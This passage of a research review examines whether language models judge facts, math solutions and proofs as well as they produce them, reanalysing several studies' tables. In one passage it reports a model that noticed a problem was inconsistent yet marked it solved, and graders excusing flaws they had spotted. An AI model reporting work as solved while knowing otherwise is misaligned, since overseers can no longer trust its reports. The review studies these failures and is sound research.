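On average, GPT 5.4 gets 84% of verdicts right for the 2013 games and states the score correctly 50% of the time. But guessing would get 50% of verdicts right and almost no scores. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting 50 from the verdict accuracy, which leaves 34, lower than the 50 for stating the score. This overcorrects, because even a perfect judge would get only 50. Dividing the 34 by the 50 points available above chance, as in the adjusted agreement scores earlier, gives 68%. This reduces the gap for these games from 34 points to 18.

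The same correction nearly eliminates the gap in the averages over all three kinds of fact:

| Model | States the fact | Verdicts correct | Verdicts after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

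Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap in favor of verdicts. The raw gap does grow, from 28 to 39 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and from 18 to 31 for Gemini. But a model that knew nothing would show a gap of about 50 points, so the raw gap tends to be larger the less a model knows. After rescaling, the smaller models don't show a wider gap.

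These averages can hide a gap in the middle range because they include lottery draws that models could barely recall and stock prices that they knew well. The controlled experiments are also less vulnerable to this problem, since the accuracy of the models' verdicts rose well above chance while the models could still state almost none of the facts. But the large raw gaps in the newest models are weak evidence that they judge facts better than they state them.

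Refusals also complicate the comparison. GPT 5.4 often declined to state lottery numbers, which lowered its production score, but no model declined to give a verdict. Some verdicts had little to do with the facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers for a 2002 draw on the grounds that statements in prompts like this one often match the dataset they come from.

Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium didn't help it state more facts, as its production score stayed at 45%. At medium effort, it accepted more of the true claims (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61% instead of 64%).

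### How the finding fits with the paradox

West and colleagues found that models could write well but had trouble choosing the right text or answering questions about it. Davidson and colleagues don't think this contradicts their own findings. They divide the gaps between producing an answer and judging one into factual, computational (as when a puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check) and aesthetic. They think West and colleagues studied a different class of task, which need not work the same way, and they consider it an open question why the gaps point in opposite directions.

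The classification helps, but it doesn't explain what reverses the gap. One possible cause is the number of acceptable answers. A news article has many good summaries, so a model can write one without being able to identify which of four options the testers prefer, whereas a basketball game has only one final score. The wrong answers also differed, since the hardest ones in the 2023 study were fluent summaries with a single altered detail.

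Both results can also be true of the same model, because West and colleagues compared models with people, while Davidson and colleagues tested no people.

### What the models already knew

The eight models had already been through post-training, so they could already answer yes-or-no questions before they were trained on any invented facts. Davidson and colleagues chose such models because poor question answering would have confounded the results. They also presented each training sentence as a message from a user, because otherwise the models became much worse at following instructions.

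The experiments therefore show how a model that can already judge learns something new, but not that next-token prediction taught it to judge. The researchers also introduced the facts after pretraining, in short, clear sentences repeated many times. They compare this to midtraining and say that a direct test at the scale of pretraining has yet to be done.

A model learning from scratch also has to learn the question format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to give a base model a multiple-choice question. A tester can ask the model to pick a letter from A to D, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer.

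Comparing probabilities works earlier in training than choosing letters. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open model, says the model learned to choose letters only after about 1 trillion tokens. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) found that scores based on probabilities leveled off much earlier than scores based on letters. It concludes that the main difficulty was the format rather than the knowledge. For models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, the difference between the two kinds of scores was negligible or absent.

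Published results that Gu and colleagues collected for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, suggest that stronger models can even do better when they choose a letter than when they are scored by the probabilities they give the answers. Llama 2 7B scored about 53% with probabilities and 54% with letters, while Llama 3 8B scored 60% and 79%. A model early in pretraining can therefore favor the right answer before it can select it when asked. The models in *The Future of Facts* were well past that stage.

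### Catching errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tested snapshots of OLMo-2 to see how error detection develops before any post-training. It counted correct final answers and used another model to check whether the text openly acknowledged a mistake, as in "Wait, we forgot the cow!" On math problems with planted errors, correct answers that came with an acknowledgment became much more common with more pretraining (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of computing power), while correct answers without one showed no trend.

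To measure how much "Wait," helped, the researchers also tested the models with no prompt and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with no prompt, models recovered from the planted errors more often as pretraining went on. When a model responded to "Wait," by acknowledging an error, it did about as well as with "Wait, I made a mistake"; otherwise, it did about as well as with no prompt.

On trivia questions the models had answered wrongly, computing power had a correlation of 0.73 with acknowledging the error but only 0.09 with reaching the right answer. This looks like another case of recognition developing before production, but because every item in the test contained an error, the same result would appear if models simply became more likely to write "I made a mistake" after "Wait,".

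A fair test also needs correct solutions, to measure how often a model flags an error that isn't there. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the base version of OLMo 3 in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They gave the model the beginnings of solutions, with and without a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. It did so after 47% of the beginnings with an error and 20% of those without. The model could therefore detect errors to some extent, but not reliably.

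### How often do base models check themselves?

*From Emergence to Control* found that a base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflected spontaneously in only 0.6% of its attempts. The researchers also gave the model reasoning written by a fine-tuned version of itself, cut off just before the fine-tuned version had written something like "wait". The base model then reflected 18.6% of the time. It had therefore reflected so little on its own partly because it rarely wrote the kind of reasoning that leads to reflection.

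The 0.6% rate doesn't apply to base models in general. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found a fair amount of reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model. The training data also seems to matter a great deal. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo 3 wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, when the data included written-out reasoning.

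Midtraining still uses next-token prediction, so this is close to the experiment needed to test the causal reading, which would change the text but keep the same loss. The result suggests that base models rarely check themselves because their training text contains little checking. But the researchers measured reflection by counting a word, which can miss some reflection and include text where the model isn't reflecting. Also, written-out reasoning like this often comes from reasoning models, which were trained with rewards for correct answers. If the text used here came from such models, the labels may have affected OLMo 3 indirectly through it.

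### Does judging improve with more pretraining?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well models judge their own answers. They used base models so that post-training would not affect the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each one. The researchers kept the answers the model rated highly and calculated how much more accurate these were than the full set. They call this increase the generation–verification gap, although it measures the benefit of filtering rather than the difference between a model's accuracy in judging answers and its accuracy in producing them.

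They also calculated a relative version. If *p* is the share of a model's answers to a question that are right, and *p′* is the share after filtering, the relative gap is the average over all questions of

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

This is the fraction of the possible improvement that filtering achieved. For the Qwen-1.5 family on school mathematics, with the model reasoning before each yes-or-no verdict, the results were:

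| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gain in percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.02 | −0.03% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.58 | 4.45% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.36 | 8.22% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 4.07 | 14.06% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.79 | 7.77% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 3.07 | 15.31% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 3.55 | 21.82% |

The smallest model gained nothing from judging its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, provided the method of judging is suitable. The table shows a clear rise but also a dip at 14 billion parameters. Ratings from 1 to 10 produced a smaller dip at 7 billion. The gain in percentage points shows no consistent trend.

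A rising relative gap doesn't prove that the models judge better, for much the same reason as in the study by Kadavath and colleagues. The judge in that example always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, yet its relative gap rises from 23% when a tenth of the answers are right to 60% when half are.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by having different judges filter the same answers. In the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, judges with more pretraining produced larger gains. With the same judge, the gains shrank as the model writing the answers became stronger, presumably because its errors were harder to spot. This is good evidence that pretraining improves judgment without correctness labels, though it doesn't show whether judgment improves faster than production.

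On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, they found that filtering never improved accuracy by as much as one percentage point. They suggest that a model either has the relevant fact or doesn't, so judging the answer adds little.

Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that models had seen these facts often enough to judge and state them about equally well. That is hard to believe of Qwen-2 72B, which answered only 41% of the questions correctly. A likelier explanation is that these models had to reject their own wrong answers, while those in Davidson and colleagues' study rejected claims that the researchers had made up. A model can know a basketball score well enough to reject a randomly altered one and still accept the wrong score it would have written itself.

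Sudoku gave the opposite result. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering helped only the largest models much, though it should help a lot because checking a finished grid is easy compared with filling one in. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% correct to 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 2%. Song, Zhang and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus, so the smaller models would have had to work out how to check a grid without examples.

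## Do models trained to reason still judge worse than they produce?

Song, Zhang and colleagues tested base models so that post-training would not affect their results. The models that are now best at mathematics have had a great deal of post-training, mostly reinforcement learning on final answers. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasoning models can judge reasoning as well as they produce it.

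### Right answers for bad reasons

There is a shortcut for grading mathematics, which is to solve the problem yourself and check whether the student got the same answer. It usually works, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. To defeat the shortcut, Sun and colleagues took solved problems from three mathematical collections (GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench) and made 1,001 items that pair a right answer with bad reasoning. Each has one of four flaws:

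- **Missing premises (258).** The researchers deleted a fact from the question, but the solution still uses it.
- **Shuffled reasoning (259).** The steps are in random order, so the solution uses numbers before working them out.
- **Missing reasoning (228).** The solution skips an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning (256).** Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the solution to assert the answer in grand language instead of deriving it. One example invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to count toy trucks.

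There were also two control sets of 861 solutions each. In one, the reasoning and the answer were both right, and in the other, both were wrong. A grader who only compared final answers would grade all the controls correctly and misgrade all 1,001 flawed solutions.

The models graded each solution from 0 to 3. A 3 counted as accepting the solution, and anything lower as rejecting it. All nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. But o1 rejected only 25.2% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, and GPT 5 rejected 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

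Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have been recognizing its style. When the researchers had it imitate the original solutions, the five models they retested still rejected between 89% and almost 100% of its solutions.

### How people did

Sun and colleagues measured production and judgment in the same people, which the 2023 study of the paradox had not done. They had 195 American adults each solve three problems and grade nine solutions, with a small bonus for every correct item. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and rejected 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Sun and colleagues conclude from this gap of about 6 points that people judge reasoning nearly as well as they produce it.

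However, guessing makes people's judgment look better than it was. They also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, so some of their correct rejections were probably indiscriminate. To correct for this, we can add the percentage of sound solutions accepted to the percentage of flawed ones rejected and subtract 100. As with the adjusted agreement scores earlier, guessing then earns 0 and perfect grading earns 100. The models accepted between 90.5% and 96.6% of sound solutions, which gives a range for each:

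| Grader | Problems solved | Flawed solutions rejected | Grading score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% | 58 |
| o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% | 16–22 |
| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% | 42–48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | at least 94.7% | 53.7% | 44–50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least 94.7% | 78.9% | 69–76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% | 74–80 |

On this scale, people were 23 points worse at judging than at solving. Fable 5's gap was between 15 and 26 points, so it may be no larger than the human gap. GPT 5's gap was at least 46 points. The older models were clearly worse judges than these people, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 were better.

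The human study also used only grade-school problems from GSM8K, while many of the models' problems came from MATH, which is harder and on which the models judged worse. This makes the comparison unfair to the models. But people who could solve 95% of the problems, as the models can, would probably have judged better than these participants did.

People spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem, but the models wrote more when grading a flawed solution than when solving a problem. Their grading mistakes therefore don't seem to come from answering too quickly.

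### Is a missing step an error?

The nine models caught most of the circular solutions. Many had trouble with shuffled ones, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Sun and colleagues give exact figures for three open models, which show the same pattern. These are the percentages of flawed solutions each one rejected:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
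| Missing premises | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 17.2 | 50.0 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 13.7 | 37.5 |

People were close to chance on missing steps too, and one problem shows why. Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution says that he has 40 miles left after the first stop, so he rode 25 miles between the stops. It leaves out the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek R1 noticed the omission but called it minor and gave full marks, as many teachers would.

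The instructions listed "logical leaps" as a reason for a low grade, but none of the six worked examples was marked down for a missing step. One example solution skipped a subtraction, but the explanation for its grade of 0 mentioned only invented premises. Another example gave a shuffled solution 1 out of 3 because of its order, so accepting shuffled solutions went against the instructions more clearly than accepting solutions with missing steps. GPT 5.4 still gave full marks to a shuffled solution, with the comment that the order was "not ideal".

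Missing steps alone can't explain the gap for the older models. GPT 5 accepted about 484 flawed solutions, and only 228 in the whole dataset had a missing step. Even if it accepted all 228, it must also have accepted about a third of the other flawed solutions. Fable 5, the best model, accepted only about 166, so all of those could have had missing steps. Its gap might mostly reflect a disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out.

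### Noticing a flaw and excusing it

Sun and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to classify the reasoning that the models wrote while grading and find out how the grading went wrong. Some companies release only a summary of this reasoning. On many flawed solutions, the grader solved the problem itself, confirmed that the solution's answer was correct, then missed the flaw or made up a justification for it. These justifications largely disappeared when the solution's answer was wrong. The researchers call this an answer confirmation bias.

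The classifications are fairly rough. When the researchers labeled 100 examples by hand, they agreed with Haiku 73% of the time on whether the grader had solved the problem first or traced the steps. Their counts give a Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.45. The researchers also told Haiku that every solution contained a deliberate flaw and defined solving first as a workflow in which the grader glosses over the student's steps, so using the labels as evidence is partly circular.

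Some of the excuses are also better than one would expect from the labels. In the solution about toy trucks, the student wrote that 20 is the number which, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60". GPT 6 Astra read this as the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60 and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues count that as inventing an equation the student never wrote, but the equation is a fair translation of the sentence. The solution is badly written and never shows how to find 20, though it states the condition 20 must meet.

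*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) provides a clearer case. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull, and a gauge reading contradicts the other data. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, but still returned a solution and marked the problem as solved. GPT-6-Astra reported that the problem couldn't be solved. Fable 5.1 had detected the flaw, but a test based only on its final verdict would have recorded a failure to detect it.

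### What the activations show

Sun and colleagues looked for the same split inside four open models. In GPT-oss-20B, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each solution, before the model began its evaluation. They used sound solutions that the model later accepted and flawed ones that it later rejected. The probe distinguished new examples of the two kinds with about 89% accuracy, but on flawed solutions that the model accepted, the probe was right less than half the time. The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of the reasoning.

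But the flawed solutions that the model rejected also had right answers, so the right answers alone can't explain why the probe worked on one group and failed on the other. The kind of flaw may explain it better. If the rates in the table above hold throughout the dataset, about 40% of the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B rejected were circular, compared with about 4% of those it accepted. Circular solutions are full of distinctive jargon, so a probe that had learned to detect jargon would fail in the same way. The researchers did check that a probe trained on random labels does no better than chance, but this only rules out memorization.

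A second set of probes, trained on all the groups together, gave a different result. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe identified 84% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while the model rejected only 23%, so the probe must have caught most of the ones the model accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim elsewhere that a linear probe can't separate accepted flawed solutions from sound ones. The probe had a smaller advantage on missing steps (57% against 41%) and none on missing premises.

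A model may have information about a shuffled solution that it doesn't use in its verdict, as Gekhman and colleagues found for facts. Or it may encode only that the order is unusual, not that this makes the reasoning invalid. When a premise is missing, the model may not detect the problem at all.

The signal also changed while the models wrote their evaluations. The researchers trained probes at ten points in the evaluations. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B accepted, the estimated probability that the reasoning was sound began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. This is consistent with a model that starts out uncertain and is moved toward approval by its own written evaluation.

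### Swapping the answer

Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer causes the wrong verdict, which probes can't show. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies in which the final answer was 1 higher, such as 10 instead of 9. They recorded the model's activations at the answer in each copy. Then they ran the model on the original solution again, replacing the activations at the right answer with those from the wrong one. Depending on the model, between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped from "correct" to "incorrect". The proportion was similar for every kind of flaw.

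This shows that the answer strongly affects the verdict, as it should, since any competent grader rejects a solution with a wrong answer. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the swap, it rejected the solution because a coefficient should have been 21, not 22, and it never mentioned the circular reasoning. The changed verdict shows that the model was checking the answer, but it doesn't show that the right answer had kept it from seeing the flaw. A better test would remove the answer and have the model judge whether the remaining steps are valid.

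The answer check wasn't always reliable either. When the researchers changed the answer in the text, Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions. At least in this small model, many of the mistakes can't come from confirming a right answer, because the answer was wrong.

### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

Sun and colleagues blame reinforcement learning on final answers, which gives the same reward to a sound solution and a lucky one. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also points out that this training doesn't directly supervise the quality of the reasoning. In one respect this argument is stronger than the one about pretraining, because pretraining at least rewards a model for predicting the written verdicts in its corpus, while a reward for the final answer ignores the steps.

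But Sun and colleagues didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, and they say that future work should. The trend among the nine models doesn't obviously support the idea that rewards for final answers damage judgment. One of the earliest models, o1, did worst, and some of the newest did best. If the idea were right, more such training should have made judgment worse, unless developers had also added something to counteract the damage. The researchers suspect that the developers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 added something like this.

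The researchers tested three process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, and a general-purpose judge called Jev. The four rejected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. They caught 74% to 91% of the circular ones but only 18% to 49% of those with a missing step. If models trained to check steps also fail, a lack of such training can't be the whole explanation.

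Sun and colleagues plausibly reply that the labels for steps often come from final answers too. To label a step without paying experts, developers can have a model continue the solution from that point many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If a strong model continues Henry's problem from just after the missing subtraction, it will nearly always reach 25 miles anyway, so the faulty step gets a high score. The better the model is at solving problems, the more errors it will repair, and the less the score will show about whether the step was correct. Testing a checker trained only on labels from people would show whether this is the reason, but the researchers didn't do that. They also suggest that the checkers pay too little attention to earlier steps, which would make it hard to notice that one is missing.

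*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* comes closer to testing the cause. Its copies of three small models, trained either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions, also judged solutions written by another model. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
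| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve barely changed how well one of the smaller models judged and made the other worse, but it helped the largest model almost as much as training to judge did. The paper concludes that getting better at solving doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging, which fits the two smaller models better than the largest. These results don't suggest that rewarding final answers consistently damages judgment. Such rewards may just improve production without improving judgment as much.

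Judgment of this kind also didn't help much when the models chose among their own answers. The researchers combined a majority vote over the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions with the model's own verdicts on them. When the model had been trained to solve problems, adding the verdicts lowered its accuracy on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, from 15.8% to 13.6%. When it had been trained to judge solutions, adding them made no difference on Minerva and raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points on three other sets.

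These tests counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so they don't show how either kind of training affects judgments of flawed reasoning. The models had also undergone other post-training before the experiment.

Pretraining may still be the cause of the gap if the weakness in judgment existed before reinforcement learning, which then improved only production. The results from the small Qwen models fit that explanation somewhat better than the idea that reinforcement learning created the gap, but nobody has yet run the decisive comparison. Researchers could run it on OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from different stages of training. They could give each version the flawed solutions and see when the gap appears.

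### Two solutions side by side

The shortcut also fails when a grader has to choose between two solutions with the same right answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave 500 such pairs to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. Most of these are fine-tuned language models. Each pair began as two sound solutions, one clearer than the other. The researchers then replaced the clearer one with a version whose reasoning was broken.

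The typical model's probability for the solution with broken reasoning fell by 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jev, one of the eight models, was also one of the four judges that did poorly on single solutions in the study by Sun and colleagues. These results suggest that the models can often detect broken reasoning when they have a sound solution to compare it with, even though they don't reject it when it stands alone. Hu and Levy found something similar for grammar. But the flaws in the pairs differed from those in the single solutions, and may have been more obvious.

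### Judging proofs

Proofs are a harder test, because there is often no final answer to compare. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had models write proofs for 200 undergraduate and 45 doctoral-level problems. The models also judged 888 proofs that other models had written and experts had checked. The researchers deliberately chose proofs on which an automatic judge had given conflicting verdicts. These are some of the results, with the last column rescaled as before:

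| Model | Undergraduate proofs | Doctoral proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Grading score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 34 |

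Four of the five models score lower for judging proofs than for writing undergraduate ones. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, could write few valid proofs but was still some use as a judge. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher for judging than for writing doctoral-level proofs. Whether a reasoning model judges worse than it produces therefore depends heavily on how hard the production task is. Neither comparison is exact, because the proofs they judged came from both levels.

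To compare writing and judging more directly, Kong and colleagues looked at 31 doctoral problems that appeared in both tests. Across 11 models, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones for the right reason (a rank correlation of 0.78). But they tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49), so writing skill was only weakly correlated with overall skill at judging (0.21). When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was almost always because it was too strict. For example, it often treated a conventional omission as a serious error.

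This is the opposite of the pattern in school mathematics, where the models were too lenient about missing steps. The contrast makes the missing-step results less clear as evidence of poor judgment. How much a solution may leave out depends on its reader, so a model could follow the mathematics perfectly and still accept more or fewer omissions than the experts would.

Instructions can improve how well models judge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that prompt wording affected accuracy in all six models it tested. Combining specialized prompts improved smaller models by up to 9.1 percentage points, enough for Qwen3.5-35B to match Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models could evidently check proofs better than they did when given only a general request for a verdict.

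Still, developers have seen the weakness in their own systems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often call a proof valid even when it has obvious logical errors. When a model wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even though a separate verifier easily found faults. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem but calls verification the easier task, noting that it usually earns higher rewards in training. This is weak evidence, since a guess is far more likely to be right for a yes-or-no verdict than for a written solution.

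Training that rewards judgment directly seems to help. Shao and colleagues based 0.76 of the reward on the proof and 0.24 on the model's assessment of it. A model that wrote a worthless proof got nothing for calling it perfect but up to 0.24 for accurately describing its faults. After training, the model could pick out its better proofs, and it usually identified the real gaps in those it couldn't complete. Kong and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct verdicts made it reject more invalid proofs but also more valid ones. When they rewarded sound explanations, used more varied examples and accepted a proof only if all eight of the model's checks approved it, the model scored 82.1 on 94 new proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.
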